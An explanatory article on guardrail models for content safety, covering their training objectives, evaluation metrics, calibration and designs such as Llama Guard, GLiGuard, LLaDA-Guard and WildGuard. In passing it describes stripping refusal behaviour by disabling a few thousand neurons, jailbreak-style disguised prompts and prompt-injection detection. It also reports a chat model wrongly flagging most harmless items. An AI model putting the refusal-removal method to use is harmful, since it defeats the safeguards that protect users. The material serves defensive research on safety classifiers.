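# Guardrail models for content safety: how they are built, and what supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation each contribute

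## What guardrail models do and how language models are trained

A guardrail model, or guard, is a language model that checks whether text breaks a safety policy, the written rules on what content a service does not allow. It works alongside a general-purpose model, which replies to users and can do many tasks, such as writing code. The guard checks the user's message, the reply, or both together, and outputs a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The service then acts on this verdict.

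Guardrail models and general-purpose models both start with pretraining on a very large body of text. Developers then put a general-purpose model through several further stages of training. Most guardrail models get only one of these, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given target outputs. It is hard to judge whether guardrail models lose anything by stopping there without knowing what the later stages do for general-purpose models.

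### What a guard reads and returns

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, define a guard as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible texts and the two values stand for harmless and harmful. Many guards return more than this label, such as a category of harm from a taxonomy (a fixed list that might include violence or self-harm) or a score between 0 and 1 that the service compares with a cut-off.

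*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reviews Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and several other guardrail models, and finds that they all follow the same template. Developers take a decoder model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and fine-tune it to write a short structured verdict, typically with the policy in its prompt. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", established this template in 2023. The template is flexible but takes a lot of compute, because these guards typically have 7 to 22 billion parameters and every guarded exchange needs at least one extra pass through one of them. The paper's own guards are encoders, which read the whole text at once and score a list of labels without writing anything. Their median time on an input of 1,024 tokens was under 30 milliseconds.

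A guard can check the prompt before the general-purpose model receives it, or check the reply afterwards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that classifies prompts so that the service can allow, block, log, reroute or escalate them. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard on replies, in effect with the formula $y' = G(M(x))$. The general-purpose model $M$ turns the prompt $x$ into a reply, and the guard $G$ either passes that reply on as $y'$ or returns nothing. A guard on replies usually needs the prompt too, since "yes, about two hundred of them" could answer a question about wedding guests or one about sleeping pills. Guards can also check the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such models, scores guards separately on the prompt, the written reasoning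 and the final reply.

General-purpose models are also trained to refuse harmful requests themselves. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes a common method in which developers collect pairs of replies to the same request, mark the refusal as preferred and the harmful answer as rejected, and train the model towards the preferred one. The same weights then produce both refusals and ordinary replies, so the service gets no separate verdict to inspect or adjust. The refusal behaviour can also be fragile. The paper cites several studies in which a few thousand neurons produced most of the refusal behaviour, so anyone with the weights could switch those neurons off and leave the model's other abilities almost intact.

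That attack can't reach a guard on a company's own servers, though such a guard has no effect on a copy of the general-purpose model that somebody runs at home. The guard's main practical advantage is that the company can update, calibrate and monitor it without changing the model that writes the replies. The advantage of a model that refuses is that it can answer the harmless part of a request and decline the rest, whereas a guard can only pass or stop the text. Services have reason to use both, and *HaloGuard 1.0* presents its guard as one layer on top of a model already trained to behave safely.

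### The stages of a general-purpose model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. This makes it good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then kept going with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009.

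Lambert divides post-training, which follows pretraining, into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. Preference optimisation makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one, and mostly shapes style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model try problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and makes successful responses more likely.

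*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for every stage of one such pipeline, which produced two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Pretraining for the first version used 15 trillion tokens, and the new version added about 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. The text part of SFT had 3.7 million samples, of which only 13,765 came from the dedicated safety set. The original replies in that set sometimes refused harmless prompts and occasionally answered dangerous ones, so the team generated new replies with gpt-oss-safeguard, itself a guard model. Reinforcement learning then used 349,300 prompts, and preference optimisation used a set of about 246,000. Preference optimisation was the second-to-last stage for the smaller model and the last for the larger.

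The preference stage raised the average score on the team's development tests from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger, with safety up by 3.9 and 5.4 points. A side experiment on the smaller model is more informative because it started several methods from the same SFT model. That model scored 80.2 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. Preference optimisation on a fixed set of replies from other models left the score almost unchanged at 80.0. When the pairs came from the model's own fresh replies, ranked by a judge model, the score rose to 86.1, about the same as with reinforcement learning (85.8). Using the two in sequence raised it to 89.6. On this test, at least, the source of the pairs mattered more than whether there was a preference stage.

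Training recipes vary widely and have grown more elaborate. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training a separate specialist model for each of many skills, then merging the specialists into one final model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 had nine.

### The training objectives

Each post-training method comes down to a quantity that training pushes up or down. For SFT it is the loss

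$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the training set, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. Each example has an input $x$ and a target output $y$ made of $m$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_m$. The term $p_\theta(y_j \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model gives the $j$-th target token, given the input and all earlier target tokens. Pretraining uses the same loss, but SFT leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

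For a guard that outputs a single token, $m$ is 1 and the sum reduces to $-\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$, the ordinary loss of a classifier. If the correct verdict is "unsafe", a guard that gives it probability 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the correct verdict also lowers that of the wrong one, so a later preference stage has little to add to a one-token verdict.

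Preference optimisation used to be laborious. Developers first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to find a model with high rewards that stayed close to the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the older procedure has a known best solution,

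$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

in which $p^*$ is the ideal model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model (normally the SFT model, held fixed), $r(x,y)$ the reward for output $y$ on input $x$, and $\beta$ a positive number that sets how costly it is to move away from the reference. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice because it runs over every possible output. Solving for the reward gives

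$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The standard model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of preferring one output to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both outputs answer the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

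The training set $D$ now holds triples of an input $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

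*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) belongs to reinforcement learning, where "policy" is the name for the model under training and has no connection with a safety policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm that needs a second network, of about the same size as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that estimate from the model's own attempts. For each input the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of the $i$-th output is

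$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of $o_i$ gets this same advantage. Training makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how far an update gains by moving a probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

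If a model gives four answers to an input, three right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. If all four were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that input. With rewards of this kind, GRPO learns from hard samples, the inputs that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong over repeated attempts. In the original experiment, which used about 144,000 questions and 64 outputs per question, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

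### Building a guard

The usual route to a guard has seven steps.

1. Write the policy. Earlier open guards worked with roughly 9 to 14 broad categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its rules into 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, 17 of the 46 describing content that is harmless.

2. Collect content, harmless as well as harmful. A guard that has met the word "malware" only in harmful requests will stop security engineers, so the HaloGuard developers generated for every harmful subcategory a benign twin with the same topic and vocabulary and a different intent. Deng and colleagues used a second language model to write new examples and trained that generator with DPO to favour examples the guard got wrong. Preference optimisation shaped the data in their system, while the guard itself learned from an ordinary classification loss.

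3. Label the content. People can do it, or another language model, or the label can follow from how the developers generated the text. Errors here pass straight into the guard, and into the tests as well: when the HaloGuard developers examined the harmful prompts their guard had apparently missed, they judged most of them to be mislabelled. They had an interest in that answer, of course.

4. Choose a starting model. This is an already trained language model, often a small one. Deng and colleagues began with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, HaloGuard's developers with 0.8 and 4 billion.

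5. Train it, in most cases by SFT on the labelled content. Some developers keep the model's ability to write and teach it a verdict token. Others, Deng and colleagues among them, replace the final layer with one that outputs only class probabilities.

6. Set a threshold, the score above which the service flags content. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue that any gain in caught harm costs something in usability. For one finished guard with one score that is close to arithmetic, because lowering the threshold can only add flags, right ones and wrong ones alike. A better-trained guard can still improve on both counts.

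7. Deploy the guard, watch it and update it. Changing the policy is the awkward part. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), guards that learned a fixed set of categories need new labels or new training before they can handle another one.

The threshold has no counterpart in the general-purpose pipeline. A model that refuses in prose gives no single score to which a threshold could apply, and making it refuse less often generally means changing its instructions or training it again. Labelling content as safe or unsafe only loosely resembles the general-purpose step in which a judge scores rival replies. Writing a policy has a rough equivalent in the last stage of training the smaller Apertus model, where Xu and colleagues had a judge model criticise replies in the light of a published charter. Guard developers do no large-scale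 pretraining, because they start from a model that is already pretrained, and most also skip preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The main exception is guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict.

### Measuring a guard

Four numbers recur in the evaluation of guards. Recall is the share of harmful content that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which *TRACE* and most other benchmarks use as the headline figure:

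$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A service might handle 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, and use a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The guard raises 10,890 flags and 900 of them are right, so precision is about 8% and F1 about 0.15. If every flag went to a human reviewer, about eleven in twelve reviews would find nothing harmful. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same guard flags 900 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones, so precision is about 99% and F1 about 0.94. The scores differ only because the share of harmful messages has changed. To raise precision to one half on the live traffic without losing recall, the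 developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09%, less than a tenth of what it was. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would be misleading here because a program that passes everything scores 99.9%, higher than the guard's 99.0%.

F1 on a balanced test can also make a bad guard look better than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a detector from the company Deepset, built to catch prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). It caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. On a test set that is half attacks, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.71, while flagging every prompt would give 0.67. A detector from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections, which arrive inside a document or web page.

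The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) over seven benchmarks, the highest among the open guards that *HaloGuard 1.0* compares, with a recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. At those rates, the service with a million messages would see about 43,000 false flags and a precision near 2%. The real figures would probably be better, because benchmarks contain many harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, and most everyday messages don't look dangerous. How much better depends on the service's traffic and can't be determined from a benchmark score.

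## Llama Guard, a language model trained to answer safe or unsafe

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as an alternative to existing moderation tools for online comments. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists the weaknesses of those tools as guards for a chatbot. None treated a user's request and a model's answer as separate problems. Each enforced one fixed policy, and customers couldn't retrain the tools because they could reach them only through the vendor's interface. The tools also ran on small models. Meta instead fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to read a set of rules and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe".

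### The template and the training data

Every input to Llama Guard has four parts: the task, the taxonomy, the conversation and the required output format. The taxonomy is a numbered list of categories, each with a plain description of what it allows and forbids. Meta's list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The descriptions contain much of the policy. For example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

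The task line determines whether the guard judges the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe" for the reply, with "O3", the code for criminal planning, on a new line after "unsafe". The same weights handle both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

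A decoder writes from left to right, so the verdict can't depend on the category codes that follow it. A service that needs only the verdict can stop after one token. It can also get a separate verdict for each category by listing one category at a time, though this takes one pass per category.

Inan and colleagues built the training data from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. They discarded the original replies and generated new ones with an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and each reply. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, a quarter of which were held back for testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning but only 166 under weapons and 89 under self-harm.

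A model trained on these pairs alone could memorise the six categories and ignore the list in its input. The developers altered the training examples in three ways to prevent this:

- They removed random categories that the example did not violate, and kept the label.
- They removed every category that the example did violate, and changed the label to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers and changed the codes in the target output to match.

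Removing the violated categories probably matters most, because the same text then has different correct answers under different category lists, and the model can get both right only by using the list.

Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and ran just 500 steps of SFT, about one pass through the data, on one machine with eight GPUs. They used no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Llama Guard is therefore unsuitable as a chatbot. They warn that it may write unethical or unsafe text if prompted as one, because it had no safety training for conversation.

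### From the first token to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. To get a score, the service takes the logits of the two possible verdicts, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, and ignores the rest:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

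If the logits are 4.2 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe", the score is $66.7/(66.7+7.4)$, or 0.90. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, here 2.2, so logits of 10.2 and 8.0 would give the same score. A service with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this text, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would let it through.

The score made Llama Guard easier to adjust than a prompted general-purpose model of the time, because a service could raise or lower the threshold. GPT-4 returned no probabilities, so Inan and colleagues could test it at only one setting. On Meta's test prompts, GPT-4 had a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 71.7%, for an F1 of 0.816. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had recall and precision both near 87%, for an F1 of 0.872.

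### Adapting the guard to another taxonomy

For most of their tests, the developers used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764 and 0.769. The comparison favours Llama Guard because the test labels followed the taxonomy it was trained on, which included weapons, a category OpenAI's service lacked.

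A fairer test used 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy, so that OpenAI's service had the advantage.

| Guard and input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's taxonomy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's taxonomy | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's taxonomy and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Replacing the category list added only 0.010, and the examples added a further 0.025. The new list may have had little effect because the two taxonomies overlap heavily, or because the guard still relied mostly on what it had learned about Meta's categories. Results were worse for individual categories than for the overall verdict, partly because OpenAI separates hate, violence and hateful calls for violence, while Llama Guard has one category for all three.

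Further fine-tuning had a larger effect. The team trained both Llama Guard and the original Llama 2 on growing portions of ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled for toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. Before any of this training, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626, while Llama 2 did not produce well-formed verdicts. SFT on one taxonomy therefore reduced the labels needed for another by about four fifths, at least for this pair of taxonomies. Later guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard rely more on the written policy, reasoning from rules that the user supplies at run time.

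### Versions 2 to 4

Later versions kept the output format but changed the base model, the taxonomy and the languages covered. Llama Guard 2 moved to the Llama 3 family and grew to 8 billion parameters, according to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models. Llama Guard 3 started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 model of the same size, according to AI Viewer's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* also lists a smaller version with 1 billion parameters. By then the taxonomy had grown to 14 categories from the industry group MLCommons, ranging from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 3 also covered eight languages, while the first version was trained only on English.

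A separate 11-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 added support for images. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, handles both text and images in one 12-billion-parameter model. Meta made it by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that sends each token through only some of its parts, and fine-tuning the rest for safety classification, according to Replicate's *llama-guard-4-12b*. It seems to have no successor in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists version 4 as the current release as of mid-2026, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still calls it the company's latest safeguard model.

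### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90% harmful

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the texts that it scores near 0.9, about 90% should then be harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of whichever verdict the guard chose, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

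$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $N$ the total, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 64 (80%) are right, and 20 with 60% confidence, of which 12 (60%) are right. The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0$, or 12%.

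Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guards on 12 benchmarks. They describe errors above 10% as poor, and even the lowest averages were higher than that: 14.4% on prompts for WildGuard and 11.4% on replies for MD-Judge. The guards were mostly too confident. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts on one of the prompt sets had a confidence between 90% and 100%. One likely reason is that the training loss keeps falling until the correct verdict has a probability of 1, so training continues to raise the guard's confidence in verdicts it already gets right.

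A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, the difference of 2.2 in the earlier example becomes 1.1 and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The scores keep their order and none crosses 0.5, so the verdicts at that threshold don't change. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, with modest results.

| Average ECE | Prompts | Prompts, scaled | Replies | Replies, scaled |
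|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 24.0% | 22.0% |

Llama Guard's calibration improved with each version on prompts but not on replies. Its calibration on replies also varied with the model that wrote them. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on replies to jailbreak attempts, its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 17.1% for Qwen's replies to 36.5% for Koala's. A service that replaces its general-purpose model should therefore recheck its guard's calibration.

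Temperature scaling works much better when the data used to choose $T$ resemble the data to be scored. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of a pooled test set, which cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) instead trained guards to be robust to changes in wording. This made them at least as well calibrated as temperature scaling did, although calibration was not a goal of the training.

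Hu also tested Llama Guard 3 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the same balanced items. Both come from the same pretrained model, so the results offer a rare comparison between guard training and general-purpose training. Averaged over the six benchmarks they share, the chat model flagged about 82% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.5%, against about 35% for the chat model.

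Guard training thus made the verdicts better calibrated and far more selective, but it also made the model miss more unsafe content. Some of the gap between the guard and the chat model comes from the chat model's prompt. On one benchmark, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the chat model's false positive rate from 97% to 33%.

Newer versions are not necessarily better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 over seven benchmarks. They also report an average classification loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, of 0.47 for version 3 and 1.69 for version 4. A guard that always returned a score of 0.5 would do better than version 4, with a loss of 0.69.

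Because harmful messages are rare in live traffic, a guard's scores can overstate the probability of harm, and its precision falls. If a guard has an expected calibration error of zero on a balanced test, a score of 0.9 means that texts with that score are nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in live traffic, the odds that a message with that score is harmful are $9 \times 1/999$, so the probability is about 0.9%. This assumes that harmful messages in live traffic resemble those in the test, and that harmless ones do too, which won't be exactly true.

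This is less of a problem for many services, because they can choose a threshold by measuring false positives on their own traffic. To do that, they only need scores that rank texts well and are spread out enough to separate them. Some guards' scores are not spread out enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, and with the false positive rate held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

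A guard's score can also estimate the share of readers who would object to a text, rather than the probability that a single correct label applies. For *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected seven or eight volunteer ratings per text and trained a Polish guard on the share of volunteers who had flagged it. A score of 0.66 from this guard is an estimate that two thirds of readers would object.

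### GLiGuard, which classifies without writing

GLiGuard, from Fastino Labs, is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that does not generate a verdict token (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026). Its input lists the task names and their possible labels, with a special marker before each label, followed by the text to judge. The encoder processes all of this together, so its representation of each marker depends on both the text and the other labels. A small network then turns each marker's representation into a score.

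A single forward pass can classify the safety of the prompt and the reply, detect whether the reply is a refusal, and identify 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Llama Guard would need to generate more tokens to name the harm categories, and it has no output for refusals or jailbreak strategies.

The training is still supervised learning with a classification loss, on WildGuard data plus category and jailbreak labels written by GPT-4.1. As with Llama Guard, the developers shuffled the labels and dropped some at random. They also added a loss term to discourage the overconfidence they had seen in early experiments.

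GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks and 82.7 on four reply benchmarks, while Llama Guard 4 had 82.5 and 70.8. The best guards in the comparison reached 89.4 on prompts and 84.1 on replies. In these results, GLiGuard treated a prompt as unsafe if either its safety label or a harm category indicated that it was. This rule raised the prompt average by only 0.7 points. It raised the score on HarmBench, a set of attacks, by 3.2 points but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's set, where it caused more false positives.

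The gain in speed is much larger. On a 64-token text, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Much of that gap comes from the number of tokens Qwen3Guard writes, rather than its size. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, writes only "yes" or "no" and took 85 milliseconds, about three times as long as GLiGuard.

The small model wrongly flagged "Like a gun?" and a harmless marketing request that began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, but it missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. On replies from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them, its F1 was 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues leave open how well it would handle a different taxonomy, the ability that Inan and colleagues had tested most thoroughly.

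### LLaDA-Guard, which scores the text under each label

Llama Guard's training loss is computed only on the few tokens of its output. Lek and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, such as relying on a suspicious phrase and ignoring the rest of the text. Two experiments on how guards classify replies provide evidence of this. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe replies with safe and then unsafe prompts, and the share that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe was 21 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for classifying prompts and classifying replies. Changing a few words of the instruction may therefore not be enough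 to separate the two tasks.

LLaDA-Guard, the guard that Lek and colleagues built, turns the question round. It estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe", and how probable if it were "safe". The score is the difference between the logarithms:

$$s(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

If the two logarithms are −61.3 and −63.5, the score is 2.2. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.90. To classify a reply, the guard treats the prompt as given and scores only the reply's tokens.

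LLaDA-Guard starts from LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. To score each label, LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of the tokens, measures the probability the model gives them based on the visible text, and repeats this with three random selections. Training used 40,000 labelled examples and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The loss falls when the correct label scores higher than the wrong one and when the model reconstructs the text well under the correct label. A full run took less than seven hours on one GPU.

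LLaDA-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.9 across six benchmarks, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8. Its average expected calibration error of 8.75% was the lowest of the 13 guards tested, though less than a percentage point below Llama Guard 3's. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it was correct 88% of the time, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 95% for Llama Guard 3. It labelled the same safe replies unsafe 6 percentage points more often when the prompt was changed from safe to unsafe.

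Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict a verdict token directly. Scoring the text instead raised F1 by an average of 4.06 points across five benchmarks. This probably overstates the benefit of scoring, because the model had been trained to score text, not to write a verdict. A fair comparison would require training a second copy of LLaDA on the verdict token alone.

Each judgement needs six estimates, three for each label, whereas a verdict-token guard usually needs a single pass. The estimates can run in parallel, but they still take computing power that a busy service might prefer to use elsewhere. Lek and colleagues tested the guard only in English and only with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it is unknown whether the method would work with a policy that changes from one input to the next.

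## WildGuard and Aegis, and where the training labels come from

Meta never released the data behind Llama Guard, so other developers training a guard had to find their own labels. Two open data sets show the main ways to get them. For WildGuard, in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4 write and label most of the data, then paid people to check a sample. For Aegis 2.0, published in 2025, Nvidia paid people to label the conversations but needed language models to label the replies. Both organisations then trained their guards with ordinary SFT.

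### How the Allen Institute built WildGuard's data

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a training set of 48,783 prompts without a reply and 37,976 with one. They began with 13 kinds of harm, from copyright violations to cyberattacks, and listed narrower topics under each by hand. GPT-4 wrote realistic harmful requests for each topic. It also wrote harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis, and harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

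The team then disguised both harmful and harmless prompts as jailbreaks. GPT-4 extracted jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, and a generator rewrote each plain request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. If only the harmful requests were disguised, a guard could learn to treat any elaborate role-play as a sign of harm.

Synthetic prompts may not resemble what people really type, so the team added 1,888 messages from two public collections of chat logs. It also added 9,491 human-written prompts from earlier safety data sets, mostly Anthropic's. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the chat-log messages, and GPT-4 labelled the prompts from the earlier data sets.

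For 17,821 of the synthetic prompts, language models wrote one reply that complied and one that refused. An early version of the classifier often misjudged replies that helped the user but opened with a warning, so GPT-4 wrote more of these, along with matching refusals.

| Source | Prompts alone | Prompts with a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, plain, harmful | 10,451 | 12,124 |
| Synthetic, plain, harmless | 3,086 | 5,862 |
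| Synthetic, adversarial, harmful | 11,289 | 8,978 |
| Synthetic, adversarial, harmless | 11,411 | 8,678 |
| Extra replies that are hard to classify | 1,167 | 2,334 |
| Real user messages | 1,888 | 0 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 9,491 | 0 |
| Total | 48,783 | 37,976 |

GPT-4 also checked the generated replies, and the team reclassified any that GPT-4 labelled differently from what the team had requested. People then audited 500 items by labelling them. GPT-4's labels matched the majority human label 92% of the time for prompt harm, 82% for reply harm and 95% for refusal.

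Three people judged each of the 1,725 prompt-reply pairs in the test set. All the human annotation cost $4,305. The training set is about 50 times as large as the test set, which helps to explain why the team used GPT-4 to label most of it.

### One model for three questions

WildGuard is Mistral 7B fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, which took about five hours on four GPUs. For every input, it outputs three short lines stating whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful.

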